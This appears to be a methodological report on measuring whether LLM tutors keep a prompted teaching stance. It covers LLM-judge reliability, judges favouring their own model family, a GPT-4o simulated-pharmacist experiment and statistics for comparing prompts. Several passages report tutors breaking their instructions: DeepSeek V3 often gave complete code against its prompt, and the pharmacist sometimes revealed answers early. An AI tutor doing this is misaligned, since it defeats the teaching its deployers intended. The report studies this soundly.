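AI judges are fairly good at detecting whether something happened and less good at deciding whether it was done well. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues*, gave five models 50 transcripts of college students tutoring middle-school pupils in maths. The models agreed with human coders on whether the tutor praised the pupil in 94–98% of transcripts, and on whether the pupil made an error in 82–88%. Agreement was 83–89% on whether the praise was for effort, and 73–77% on whether the tutor guided the pupil to find the mistake without pointing it out.

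Those second scores overstate how well the models agreed with the human coders about the quality of praise. A transcript earned one point if model and human agreed on whether there was any praise, and another if they agreed on its quality. It earned both if they agreed that there was none, and only about 44% of the transcripts contained praise. GPT-4's score of 89% implies that it agreed with the coders about quality in roughly 60% of the transcripts that did contain praise. The two human coders agreed in 78% of such cases. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

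*DigitalCoach* (2026) studied people who coach others through computer tasks. Three human annotators labelled the coaching method in 133 of the coaches' utterances, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.76. GPT-5.4's kappa against human labels averaged 0.66, so it was somewhat less reliable than another human would have been.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports a higher figure, an average kappa of 0.79 for tutor moves labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the human reviewers made the reference labels by confirming or replacing the model's own labels. Reviewers tend to be drawn towards an answer they can see, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own labelling form, which displayed the judge's verdict. In the tutoring study, the researchers also seem to have refined the labelling prompt on the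 same 230 utterances they used to test it.

*From Tool to Teammate*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, measured how much such refinement can inflate agreement. AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote a labelling prompt to fit 80 hand-labelled sessions between students and a Socratic maths chatbot, and kappa rose from about 0.70 to 0.93. When the best agent had only 60 of the sessions and the researchers tested its prompt on the other 20, kappa averaged 0.78. The labels were for the students' behaviour, but there is no reason to expect tutor labels to avoid the same inflation.

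Some rewritten rules were bad. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in a longer version of the paper, describe one that counted any request to prove something as seeking help with understanding, so the classifier put "prove 2+2=4 for me" in that category. In their error analysis, 38% of the disagreements were over ambiguous sessions on which the human coders had also disagreed, so the model was not always at fault.

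### Surface qualities and subtle ones

*Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents* (Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis, 2025) compared an AI judge with twelve human raters on six yes-or-no questions about Socratic tutoring. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, half with a Socratic tutor and half without. The judge was LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model trained for education.

| Quality | Agreement between judge and human raters (κ) |
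|---|---|
| Encouraging tone | 0.97 (mean) |
| Clear guidance on the next step | 0.83 (mean) |
| Help without giving the answer directly | 0.62 (median) |
| Natural flow of conversation | 0.39 (mean) |
| Shows that it noticed the mistake | 0.28 (median) |
| Recognizes the mistake | 0.20 (median) |

The pattern is plausible because a judge can see tone in the wording but has to follow the student's reasoning to recognize a mistake. The individual figures deserve little weight, though, because there were only six dialogue snippets, one in each style for each of three stages of the exercise, so every kappa rests on about six pairs of answers. If a human rater said yes to half of the snippets, a single disagreement with the judge would lower kappa from 1 to 0.67. Five of the twelve raters had no familiarity with the Socratic method. Pauzi and colleagues also didn't compare the raters with one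 another, only with the judge, so the low values may partly reflect disagreement among the raters.

*ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a larger comparison, shows how much the choice of evaluator can change the measured size of an effect. In its test, a student explains a line of Java code and a tutor replies. One version of the tutor gave a direct answer, a second always asked an open question, and a third always asked a Socratic question. An adaptive version chose between the two kinds of question, and a fifth version, called No-State, asked a question without seeing the student's explanation. An AI judge, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 465 replies from 1 to 5 on grounding in the code, diagnosis of the student's understanding, actionability, leakage safety and adherence to the strategy. Three teaching assistants scored 200 of the same replies.

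The assistants' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's. The assistants did not agree well among themselves either, with an average kappa of 0.32. This is partly because nearly all replies got top marks on three of the five qualities. Exact agreement on these was 78–87%, but when almost every score is a 5, agreement by chance would be nearly as high, so kappa is uninformative. On actionability, where the replies varied more, kappa was 0.71.

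Both the judge and the human assistants scored the adaptive tutor higher than No-State, but the judge put the advantage at 1.70 points and the assistants at 0.74. Much of the gap comes from the No-State scores, which averaged 2.82 from the judge and 3.92 from the assistants. An evaluator's leniency therefore depended on the condition. All the evaluators could see the condition's name because they had to score adherence to the condition, and Gai and colleagues acknowledge that a name like "No-State" may have influenced the other scores.

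The judge gave the tutor that answered directly an average of 4.20, not far below the Socratic tutor's 4.66. It even gave that tutor 4.83 for leakage safety, more than No-State, which only asked questions. Perhaps the judge scored it leniently because it was supposed to give answers. Only the actionability scores clearly separated answering (2.83) from teaching (4.62), and the average mostly hid that difference.

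An AI judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. In a pre-registered audit, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that scores on a helpfulness rubric did not distinguish answering from teaching, while scores on a pedagogy rubric did. This makes sense, since a full solution is helpful in the ordinary sense. A general quality score is therefore weak evidence of a teaching stance, even if it closely matches human scores for general quality.

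### Judges that favour their own relatives

An AI judge may also prefer text from models of its own family. But a judge that gives its own family high marks may simply belong to a strong family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the same family's replies did better with their own family's judge than with the other judges. Judges from four families of downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared replies in pairs, 9,312 times in all. Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect.

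Familiarity may partly explain this effect. Judges found their own family's text more predictable, and the effect shrank by 61% once the analysis took predictability into account. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two replies changed places.

Other studies suggest that the bias isn't universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own replies too highly, but older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. Llama and Mistral models showed no bias towards their own families. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge from the same vendor as one of the four models did not favour that model.

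None of these studies is about tutoring. Family bias is most worrying in comparisons of tutors built on different models. If the same model plays the pharmacist under both prompts, any family bias should raise scores by a similar amount in both conditions and largely cancel out, although a prompt that moves the model further from its usual style could reduce the bias.

### A validation procedure

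The following procedure suits a study that uses an AI judge to compare two prompts. Most of it also applies to a study with a single human coder.

1. Draw a sample from each condition, including early and late turns, and have two people label it independently. They should see the preceding dialogue but neither the prompt nor the judge's verdict. They then settle their disagreements, and their original kappa is reported for each category.

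2. Use one part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and keep another part untouched until the instructions are final. Whole sessions should go into one part or the other, since turns from the same session resemble each other.

3. Sample rare categories on purpose. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 2,000 turns as leaks. The coders check all 100 and confirm 60. They also check 300 of the 1,900 unflagged turns, mixed in with the flagged ones, and find 3 leaks, which suggests about 19 in total. The estimated leakage rate is then 79 in 2,000, or 4.0%, and the judge's sensitivity is 60/79, or 76%. But 3 in 300 is a shaky basis. The number of missed leaks could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 55, and the sensitivity anywhere from 52% to 94%. If that range is too wide, the coders have to check more unflagged turns.

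4. Report sensitivity and specificity for each category within each condition. The misclassification formula can then be turned round to correct the observed share: true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This needs many labels. In the example with a true difference of 40 points, labelling 100 problematizing and 100 other utterances in each condition would still leave a margin of about 13 points either way, before counting the uncertainty from the sessions themselves. One shared sample of 200 would halve the margin, but only by assuming equal error rates, and that assumption failed in Fiedler's biology example. With very few labels the correction breaks down altogether. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four shares corrected with it came out below zero.

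5. Run a second judge from another model family, ideally one unrelated to the tutor's model as well. Humans should read the cases where the judges disagree, plus some where they agree, because two judges can be fooled by the same question mark. If the difference between the prompts changes sign with the judge, the study hasn't established one.

6. Count the verdicts that never arrived. In the first run of the ExplainRoute judge, all 465 outputs were unusable because a length limit cut them off before the scores. That was easy to notice. If only the long replies had failed, and one prompt had produced more of them, the remaining scores would have looked normal.

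## A simulated pharmacist given two teaching styles

Güreş and colleagues used the exercise with the worried father to test whether two sets of prompts could make the same language model teach in two different ways. The exercise took place in PharmaSim Switch, a simulated pharmacy in which apprentices question a client, consult a pharmacist and then name the likely causes of the problem. The researchers randomly assigned 63 apprentices, all in the second year of a three-year vocational programme, to a "structuring-heavy" pharmacist (31) or a "problematizing-heavy" one (32). Beforehand, the groups did not differ significantly on a 20-question test about infant illness and breastfeeding, or on a short written answer about handling a customer's problem.

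The pharmacist helped the apprentices only with the case of the baby with diarrhoea. The apprentices then worked through two more cases alone, to test what they had learned. All the data on how the pharmacist taught therefore come from one session per apprentice.

### What the software did and what the language model did

Apprentices choose their questions to the father from menus, and he gives prewritten answers that vocational teachers have checked. Only the pharmacist runs on a language model, GPT-4o, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and at 0.7 the same message can get different replies. For each reply, GPT-4o received the system prompt and the five most recent interaction turns. It received information from earlier in the conversation only if the software included it in the prompt.

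The simulation chose the model's prompt with a *state machine*, a program that is always in one of a few defined states and moves between them by fixed rules. Because the apprentices picked their questions from menus, the program could always track which of the seven checklist items they had covered. Until they had covered all seven, the pharmacist stayed in a data-collection state, with a prompt to help the apprentice question the client. The program then switched to a data-interpretation prompt, and the pharmacist helped the apprentice think about causes. Each teaching style had its own prompt for each state. According to epfl-ml4ed's *PharmaSim-Switch*, the research group's online repository, a set of general instructions stayed the same throughout the session.

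The program also checked the conversation with the pharmacist for the four possible causes, and it didn't let apprentices go on to the final diagnosis until at least one had come up. So GPT-4o didn't have to keep track of the checklist or decide when to move on. When the pharmacist announced that an apprentice had covered 66% of the checklist, it was presumably repeating the program's count.

### How the coders labelled the replies

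Software split the conversations into sentences. Two of the paper's authors independently coded ten conversations, five from each group, which contained 328 sentences by the pharmacist and 90 by apprentices. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66 for the pharmacist's sentences and 0.62 for the apprentices'. One of the two coded the remaining conversations alone. At the average session lengths that Güreş and colleagues report, the 63 sessions contain about 1,800 pharmacist sentences, so a single coder labeled more than four fifths of them.

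A kappa of 0.66 is acceptable for comparing broad categories, but it is weak evidence of agreement on rare ones. Pharmacist mistakes made up 1–2% of sentences, so the double-coded sample probably contained between three and seven of them, too few to show how reliably the coders recognized a mistake. The coders also knew the theory behind the study, and Güreş and colleagues don't mention hiding which pharmacist the coders were reading, which would have been hard to do.

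### Two different pharmacists

For each apprentice, Güreş and colleagues calculated the share of the pharmacist's sentences in each category, then compared the groups. Structuring was significantly more common under the structuring prompts, and problematizing was significantly more common under the problematizing prompts. If the prompts had made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The shares of affirmations and mistakes did not differ significantly between the groups.

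The groups also did not differ significantly in how much the pharmacist talked about each diagnostic strategy, so extra time on the checklist is unlikely to explain the difference in structuring. The difference between the prompts also appears within each of the three strategies, which is better evidence against that explanation.

| Strategy the pharmacist was supporting | Problematizing share, structuring prompts | Problematizing share, problematizing prompts |
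|---|---|---|
| Working through the checklist | 5% | About half |
| Asking about other people involved | 0% | 75% |
| Generating possible causes | 48% | 88% |

The middle row deserves less weight than the others, since both pharmacists rarely raised the subject of other people, such as the baby's mother.

The gaps here are 40 points or more. To create them from nothing, the coder would have had to be much more biased than the one in the invented example, whose expectations alone created a gap of 18 points. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on a coder. Word counts show that the structuring pharmacist had longer turns and shorter sentences, and both differences were highly significant. This shows that the two sets of prompts produced different text, though not that the teaching differed.

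The style also depended heavily on the topic. Under either set of prompts, the share of problematizing was about 40 percentage points higher for possible causes than for the checklist, a difference as large as that between the two sets of prompts. This may be mostly due to the nature of the two tasks. But the state machine swapped the prompt as soon as the checklist was complete, so a change of topic was often also a change of prompt, and the published figures don't separate the two.

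### Inside the categories

Structuring and problematizing each have three mechanisms, and both pharmacists used some much more than others. The table below shows each mechanism's share of all structuring sentences (upper half) or all problematizing sentences (lower half).

| Mechanism | Structuring pharmacist | Problematizing pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring: monitoring | 45.8% | 74.3% |
| Structuring: focusing | 32% | 19.3% |
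| Structuring: decomposing | 22% | 6.4% |
| Problematizing: eliciting articulation | 77% | 91.4% |
| Problematizing: eliciting decisions | 23% | 27.2% |
| Problematizing: surfacing gaps and disagreements | 0% | 1.3% |

The problematizing pharmacist's three problematizing shares add up to 119.9%, while the other sets of three add up to 100%, give or take rounding. Some sentences may have had two labels, or one figure may be a misprint. If the 91.4% for asking for explanations should be 71.4%, the total would be 99.9%, but this is only a guess. The correction would change that share from larger than the structuring pharmacist's to slightly smaller.

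The problematizing pharmacist rarely confronted learners with gaps and contradictions (1.3%), which is a problem for adherence because this is one of the three mechanisms that define problematizing in the theory behind the prompts. It probably did so fewer than ten times in about 700 sentences to 32 apprentices. The codebook's examples include a real contradiction, in which an apprentice rated a virus unlikely and then very likely. Güreş and colleagues illustrate the pharmacist's own use of the mechanism with a milder example, in which it tells an apprentice that they have already asked about the location of the symptoms. This points out a repetition rather than a flaw in the apprentice's reasoning. Their discussion still lists contradictions among the things this pharmacist elicited.

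There are at least two innocent explanations. The apprentices wrote only about eight sentences per session, so they may seldom have contradicted themselves, which would have left the pharmacist little to point out. GPT-4o, which played the pharmacist, also had access to only the last five turns. If an apprentice ruled out a virus early on and called it very likely ten turns later, the earlier statement was no longer available to the model. Telling these explanations apart would require counting how often the apprentices contradicted themselves, and how often both statements were still among the last five turns.

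The two pharmacists may also have differed more than the category counts show, because the labels miss some differences in style. When reporting progress, the structuring pharmacist typically gave a percentage and listed the items still missing, while the problematizing pharmacist named what the apprentice had already covered and asked whether there was anything else they would like to investigate. Both count as monitoring, but the second leaves the apprentice to find the missing items. Similarly, "What smaller questions would help you untangle this case?" counts as decomposing, a form of structuring, though it leaves the decomposing to the apprentice.

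### Partial evidence of adherence

It is harder to tell whether the pharmacists followed their prompts. Each used more of its intended kind of scaffolding than the other did, as one would expect if they had. But Güreş and colleagues set no target for how much of each kind a pharmacist should use, and "problematizing-heavy" does not specify one. About half of the problematizing pharmacist's checklist support was structuring. The pharmacist may have been ignoring its instructions, or sensibly adapting to a task that consists of ticking off items.

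The mistakes are the closest thing in the study to a record of broken rules. They included revealing answers too early and answering questions meant for the client. They made up 1–2% of sentences, a low rate compared with the programming course, where GPT-4o-mini gave complete solutions in over half its replies, although that was a smaller model with no teaching instructions. Because each session contained dozens of sentences, 1–2% comes to between about 18 and 36 mistakes across all 63 sessions. That is enough for between a quarter and just over half of the apprentices to have met one, though a few may have met several. Some of the mistakes were harmless slips, but if most were answers revealed too early, a good number of apprentices didn't have to work out the answer themselves. The paper doesn't break the mistakes down by type, so the rate of answer leakage is unknown.

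### What the apprentices did

The structuring pharmacist used more sentences per session than the problematizing one (35.1 against 22.1), but they were shorter, so the difference in words was much smaller. Multiplying the number of sentences by their average length gives roughly 390 words for the structuring pharmacist and 340 for the problematizing one, over about a dozen turns in both cases.

Apprentices visited the structuring pharmacist more often than the problematizing one (6.2 visits against 4.8). These visits also tended to be shorter (54 seconds against 74), though the difference in length just missed significance. Güreş and colleagues describe the problematizing exchanges as more student-driven, and apprentices did write more per visit in them. But the number of sentences apprentices wrote over a whole session did not differ significantly between the two styles. Their share of the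 conversation was larger with the problematizing pharmacist mostly because it wrote fewer sentences.

The kind of contribution changed more clearly. Under problematizing, a significantly larger share of the apprentices' sentences were constructive, meaning that they introduced the apprentices' own ideas. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the printed shares of active, constructive and interactive sentences add up to 125% in the structuring group and 131% in the problematizing group. A finer breakdown, which also separates correct from incorrect sentences, does add up to 100% in both groups.

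| Type of contribution | Structuring: printed share | Structuring: finer breakdown | Problematizing: printed share | Problematizing: finer breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 64.0% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Constructive | 21.5% | 9.2% | 45.5% | 37.3% |
| Interactive | 39.6% | 29.3% | 24.3% | 3.9% |

The larger figures might be averages over only the apprentices who made that type of contribution at least once, but the paper doesn't explain them. In both versions, constructive contributions are at least twice as common under problematizing.

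The finer breakdown also suggests that problematizing changed where apprentices' ideas started, without getting them to produce many more. Constructive and interactive sentences both contain new ideas, and differ only in whether the idea builds on the pharmacist's. Together, they make up 38.5% of the apprentices' sentences under structuring and only slightly more, 41.2%, under problematizing. Part of the effect follows from the definitions, because a pharmacist that suggests less leaves less to build on, so the same idea from an apprentice is more likely to count as constructive. The change could still be valuable, since an apprentice who thinks of the mother's medication unprompted has done more than one who agrees with a suggestion.

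Problematizing may have reduced the apprentices' accuracy. Güreş and colleagues write that it led to more frequent errors, and in their finer breakdown 69% of the apprentices' sentences were correct, compared with 77% under structuring. But their statistical test, which used averages of 75% and 77%, found no significant difference.

### No detected difference in learning

The two groups did not differ significantly on any diagnostic strategy in any of the cases. The pharmacists clearly taught differently, so this result can't be explained by the two styles being the same in practice. With 63 apprentices, the study could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects, so one style may still work better than the other.

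Güreş and colleagues also conclude that both styles were effective. The best support is that apprentices got better at asking about other people involved. The problematizing group's score rose from 15.6% in the case with the pharmacist to 38.5% in the next one, and the structuring group's rose from 18.3% to 40.0% by the last case. But scores for identifying and justifying possible causes fell from about 39% in the second case to between 20% and 24% for the two clients in the last and hardest case.

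The study had no group without a pharmacist, so other things could explain the improvement. After each case, apprentices saw a table of the possible causes and the evidence for each. The first table included the mother's medication, which was a strong hint to ask about the mother next time. This kind of explanation is more plausible because scores also rose in an earlier experiment without a language model. *How Instructional Sequence and Personalized Support Impact Diagnostic Strategy Learning* (Güreş, Nazaretsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 apprentices worked through the same cases. Their scores for asking about other people started at 16–19%, almost exactly where they started in PharmaSim Switch, and rose to 49–64% in the second case.

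Those 80 apprentices received personalized feedback and explicit lessons in the diagnostic strategies, so they are not a proper control group. But their results show that scores can rise this much without an AI pharmacist. The similar starting scores suggest that having the pharmacist available during the first case did little to improve this skill, which would fit with how rarely either pharmacist mentioned it.

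### One percentage per session

The study doesn't test whether the pharmacist's teaching style stays stable during a session. It reduces each apprentice's session to a single set of percentages, which would be the same whether all the problematizing came in the first half or was spread evenly. The coded sentences are in order, so they could be split into early and late turns, but these would have to be compared within each state. Apprentices worked on the checklist first and the causes later, and the problematizing pharmacist used far more problematizing for causes. Its share of problematizing would probably rise during a session, which would look like improving adherence even if it had followed its prompts equally well throughout.

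The sessions gave the pharmacist little chance to drift from its teaching style. It took about twelve turns over five or six visits of roughly a minute each. GPT-4o never had more than five turns of conversation in context alongside its instructions, and it got a new prompt when the task changed. Limiting the context and renewing the prompt may be a good way to keep a tutor to its stance, but these sessions don't show what would happen over fifty turns with the whole conversation in context.

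### Prompts and software as one package

Both groups used the same state machine, so it can't explain the difference between them on its own. But Güreş and colleagues compared two whole packages, each with general instructions, prompts for each state, a checklist tracker and a short memory. A developer who copied the problematizing instructions into a single prompt for an ordinary chatbot couldn't count on the same result. Measuring what the state machine contributes would take further groups that use the prompts without it. Neither group used a pharmacist without a prescribed teaching style, so it isn't clear how far either set of prompts moved GPT-4o from its default behaviour, and one set might account for most of the difference between the groups.

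Other researchers can add such groups, because the prompts are public in English and German. But they will soon have to use a different model, because OpenAI plans to shut down the listed GPT-4o versions for developers on 14 January 2027. It recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement. A newer model may well follow the prompts more closely, but its results would be new evidence rather than a repeat of the experiment.

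*Tailoring Scaffolding to Diagnostic Strategies* (Güres, Nazaretsky and Käser, 2026) describes a third pharmacist, a hybrid that changes its style with the task. It uses structuring for the checklist and problematizing for possible causes. When the apprentice should consider other people, it starts with problematizing and continues with structuring. The researchers ran a larger experiment with this pharmacist and 173 apprentices in January 2026, and were still analyzing the results when the paper appeared.

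The hybrid's adherence should be easier to judge, because its design specifies which kind of scaffolding to use for each task. It may be harder to show that the hybrid differs from the problematizing pharmacist. The two should behave alike on possible causes, and the problematizing pharmacist in the original study already used structuring for about half of its checklist support. If the new one does the same, the hybrid will have to structure its checklist support much more consistently to be recognizably different.

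## Comparing prompt conditions: design and statistics

A test of a teaching stance needs at least three conditions: the role with that stance, the role with a contrasting stance, and the role with no stance. The pharmacist study lacked the third, so it can't separate the effects of its two prompts. Suppose problematizing makes up 25% of a pharmacist's utterances under a structuring prompt and 55% under a problematizing prompt. If it already makes up 50% with no stance, the structuring prompt accounts for 25 of the 30 points between the two prompts, and a developer who wanted more problematizing has gained only 5 points.

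The plain condition should use the full prompt with only the teaching instructions deleted, so that the model still has a role. The bare prompt that Lee and colleagues studied would be a poor control for a pharmacist role-player because it removes the character as well as the teaching stance, and Ji and colleagues found that a role alone can change a model's replies.

Researchers also can't reuse a baseline from another study, because default behaviour depends on the task. Lee and colleagues scored each reply from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a complete solution). With the same model and prompt, replies averaged 2.91 on an assignment about search algorithms and 3.58 on one about pandas, a data-handling library. If researchers tested a Socratic tutor on the first assignment and a control on the second, the tutor would score 0.67 points lower even if the Socratic prompt had no effect. All conditions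 therefore need the same cases, the same model version and students who behave alike.

### Three strategies on three chatbots

In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), de Souza, Mehta and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as C programming teachers for beginners. One prompt told the model to teach through examples, a second through explanations and analogies, and a third by the Socratic method. Six judges with advanced programming knowledge played the beginner. Each judge worked through the same 25 exercises with all nine combinations of model and prompt and graded their own conversations, which gave 150 evaluations per combination and 1,350 in all.

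All three prompts told the model not to give immediate solutions. The table shows how often the judges said it gave the complete code anyway.

| Model | Examples | Explanations and analogies | Socratic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1-mini | 21.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.7% | 62% | 30% |

The judges could also answer "partially", which they did for another 26.7% of DeepSeek's Socratic conversations.

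The design was stronger for using the same exercises everywhere and for repeating the 4o-mini tests on the new version when ChatGPT dropped that model during the study. But the statistical tests only compare the models with one another under each strategy. They don't test for separation, meaning whether one model taught differently under different prompts.

We can't answer that question from the grades either, because each strategy was graded on its own criteria. ChatGPT averaged 4.18 out of 5 for examples and 4.63 for the Socratic method, but the variety of the examples counted toward the first grade and the use of counterexamples toward the second. The judges found analogies in 79–89% of conversations under the prompt that asked for them, but didn't record how often analogies appeared under the other prompts. They did remark that the prompts for examples and for explanations produced very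 similar replies, which suggests that these two prompts may not have produced distinct strategies, but they didn't count how often the replies were alike.

The rates in the table can be roughly compared because the judges answered the same question each time. If the evaluations were independent, DeepSeek's fall from 70.7% to 62% could easily be chance, but the fall from 62% to 30% could not. The cause of the larger fall is less clear, because the prompts differ in more than the strategy. Only the Socratic prompt told the model to ask one question at a time and wait for the answer, and not to play both teacher and student. DeepSeek tended to answer its opening instructions with a long invented dialogue, so these two rules might have reduced the number of solutions on their own. A cleaner test would put both rules in every prompt and change only the description of the strategy. It would also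 need a plain condition to show how far even the 30% is from what DeepSeek does by default.

### Repeated runs and several wordings

The same prompt can produce different conversations from one run to the next. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and run-to-run noise within a model for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and noise for 34%. At that ratio, noise variance is about eight times the variance between prompts, so averaging about eight runs per prompt makes the two roughly equal. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, and the results may not apply to the tutor that students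 will use.

A study that uses only one prompt per stance may also measure the effect of that prompt's wording. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that error from the choice of wording doesn't shrink as a study adds more cases. The remedy is to write several versions of each prompt that ask for exactly the same teaching. The size of the wording effect varies. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In safety ratings, the choice of AI judge mattered far more than the wording. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies all these factors at once, so that the main study can devote its resources to the largest sources of variance.

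The number of cases a study needs depends on what it is meant to show. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a test's questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A hundred runs of the diarrhoea case could show very precisely how a pharmacist prompt works in that case, but they provide a sample of only one case for a claim about pharmacy consultations in general.

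### Why sessions are the independent units

Utterances from the same session resemble each other. The student is the same, the model has its own earlier replies in context, and a conversation that starts with questions tends to go on with questions. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two utterances from one session are no more alike than two from different sessions, and 1 if all the utterances in a session get the same label. The *design effect* converts it into a loss of information:

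design effect = 1 + (utterances per session − 1) × ICC

With 30 utterances per session and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Thirty such sessions contain 900 utterances but only as much information as 900 / 3.9 ≈ 231 independent utterances.

Treating utterances as independent can make noise look like a real difference between prompts. Suppose 40% of 900 utterances under one prompt are problematizing, and 34% of 900 under another. A test that assumes independence gives *p* = 0.008. Accounting for the design effect almost doubles the standard error and raises *p* to 0.18.

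Doubling the number of sessions doubles the information, but making each session longer adds little. At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, a session of 30 utterances carries as much information as 7.7 independent utterances, and a session of 60 carries as much as 8.7. The figure never exceeds 10, however long the session.

The ICC of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a pilot should estimate the real value. Even a tiny ICC matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median ICC of 0.001 for exam questions from the same subject, but the median design effect was 1.88 because there were about 859 questions per subject.

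Repeated runs of one case also form a group. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, used 13 runs for each of 36 tasks. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, the 13 runs gave about as much information as one, so the analysis had to treat the 36 tasks as its units. For a tutor, ten cases with three runs each will usually be more informative than three cases with ten runs each.

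Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests ignore this kind of dependence. When they tested whether the level of help in a reply was associated with the student's next move, they treated 14,637 replies to 203 students as independent. Dividing the test statistic by the design effect gives a rough correction. The overall association would remain significant even with a design effect of 20. They also ran the test separately on the 2,683 turns in which a student had just supplied context such as an error message, about 13 per student. For that result, however, an ICC of roughly 0.03 would be enough to make it non-significant.

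The simplest remedy is to calculate one share per session and compare the shares, as Güreş and colleagues did with their *t*-tests. Another is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole sessions, which is built into *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. For more complicated designs, a *mixed model* estimates the effect of the prompt together with random differences between sessions, cases and students.

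If every case runs under every prompt, the analysis should pair results by case, because a hard case affects all conditions alike. Ignoring the pairing can make standard errors larger. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), a mixed model of exam scores that included the subject but not the individual question had standard errors a fifth larger than one that included both.

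### Shares that add up to 100%

If a pharmacist's share of structuring rises, the combined share of all other categories must fall. A paper that reports significantly more structuring and significantly less problematizing may therefore be reporting the same finding twice, and if those are the only two categories, the two tests are identical.

The traditional remedy is the *log-ratio*, the logarithm of one share divided by another. A pharmacist with 30% problematizing and 60% structuring scores ln(30/60) = −0.69, and one with the shares reversed scores +0.69. Dropping affirmations from the codebook changes all the remaining percentages but not the score. However, the logarithm of zero doesn't exist, and sessions with no problematizing utterances are common. As *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* notes, researchers have to replace zeros with a small value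 first. In a session with 15 structuring utterances and no problematizing ones, counting the zero as half an utterance gives −3.4 and counting it as a tenth gives −5.0, so a few such sessions could decide the result.

Greenacre and Erb (2026) argue in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data* that log-ratios are often unnecessary. They are most justified when the categories are an arbitrary selection from a longer list, such as five of the many minerals in a rock. When the categories cover everything and don't overlap, like the activities that fill a 24-hour day, the total is meaningful and one share really does grow at the expense of others. A codebook that gives every utterance exactly one label, including an "other" category for the rest, is complete in this way. The researcher can therefore analyze its percentages directly, which makes the results easier to read and avoids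 replacing zeros with invented values. Tests of the individual shares still overlap because the shares add up to 100%, so the researcher should choose one main contrast in advance or test all the shares together.

A *multinomial mixed model* does the second of these and allows for sessions at the same time. Koster and McElreath (2017), in *Multinomial analysis of behavior*, recommend it for observations of animals and people. One category serves as the reference, and each of the others gets an equation. With structuring as the reference, they are:

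ln(problematizing / structuring) = *a*₁ + *b*₁ × prompt + *u*₁

ln(other / structuring) = *a*₂ + *b*₂ × prompt + *u*₂

Here "prompt" is 0 for the structuring prompt and 1 for the problematizing one, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are each session's tendencies. The model works with probabilities and counts, so it can handle a session with a zero count, and long sessions carry more weight than short ones.

The coefficients are easy to misread. Suppose structuring, problematizing and other utterances make up 60%, 20% and 20% of a typical session under the structuring prompt, and 30%, 50% and 20% under the problematizing prompt. Then *b*₁ is 1.61, so the odds of problematizing rather than structuring are five times as high under the problematizing prompt. The share of other utterances hasn't changed, but *b*₂ is still 0.69 because the share of structuring, the reference category, has halved. Koster and McElreath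 therefore advise calculating and plotting the predicted shares instead of relying on the coefficients.

### Different amounts of talk

Prompts can also change how much an agent says. If one pharmacist asks for reasons in 25% of 40 utterances and another in 50% of 20, the shares differ by a factor of two, but both apprentices were asked for reasons ten times. A study should report both the share, which describes the pharmacist's style, and the count, which describes how much practice the apprentice got.

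It should also say how it averaged the shares. If problematizing makes up 10% of the utterances in a 50-utterance session and 70% in a 10-utterance session, the average of the two shares is 40%, but pooling all 60 utterances gives 20%. When one prompt produces longer sessions, the choice of method can change the size of the difference between prompts.

Longer sessions create more opportunities for violations. If an agent gives away the answer in 2% of its turns, and the turns are independent, it will do so at least once in 18% of ten-turn sessions and 33% of twenty-turn sessions. Fixing the number of turns makes the conditions comparable, but it can make a slow tutor look better than it is. De Souza and colleagues limited each conversation to between five and ten interactions. Under the Socratic prompt, Gemini sometimes began an exercise on arrays with questions about variables, and it often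 hadn't reached the exercise itself when the conversation hit the limit. Its 1.3% rate of immediate solutions includes those conversations.

### Too many comparisons

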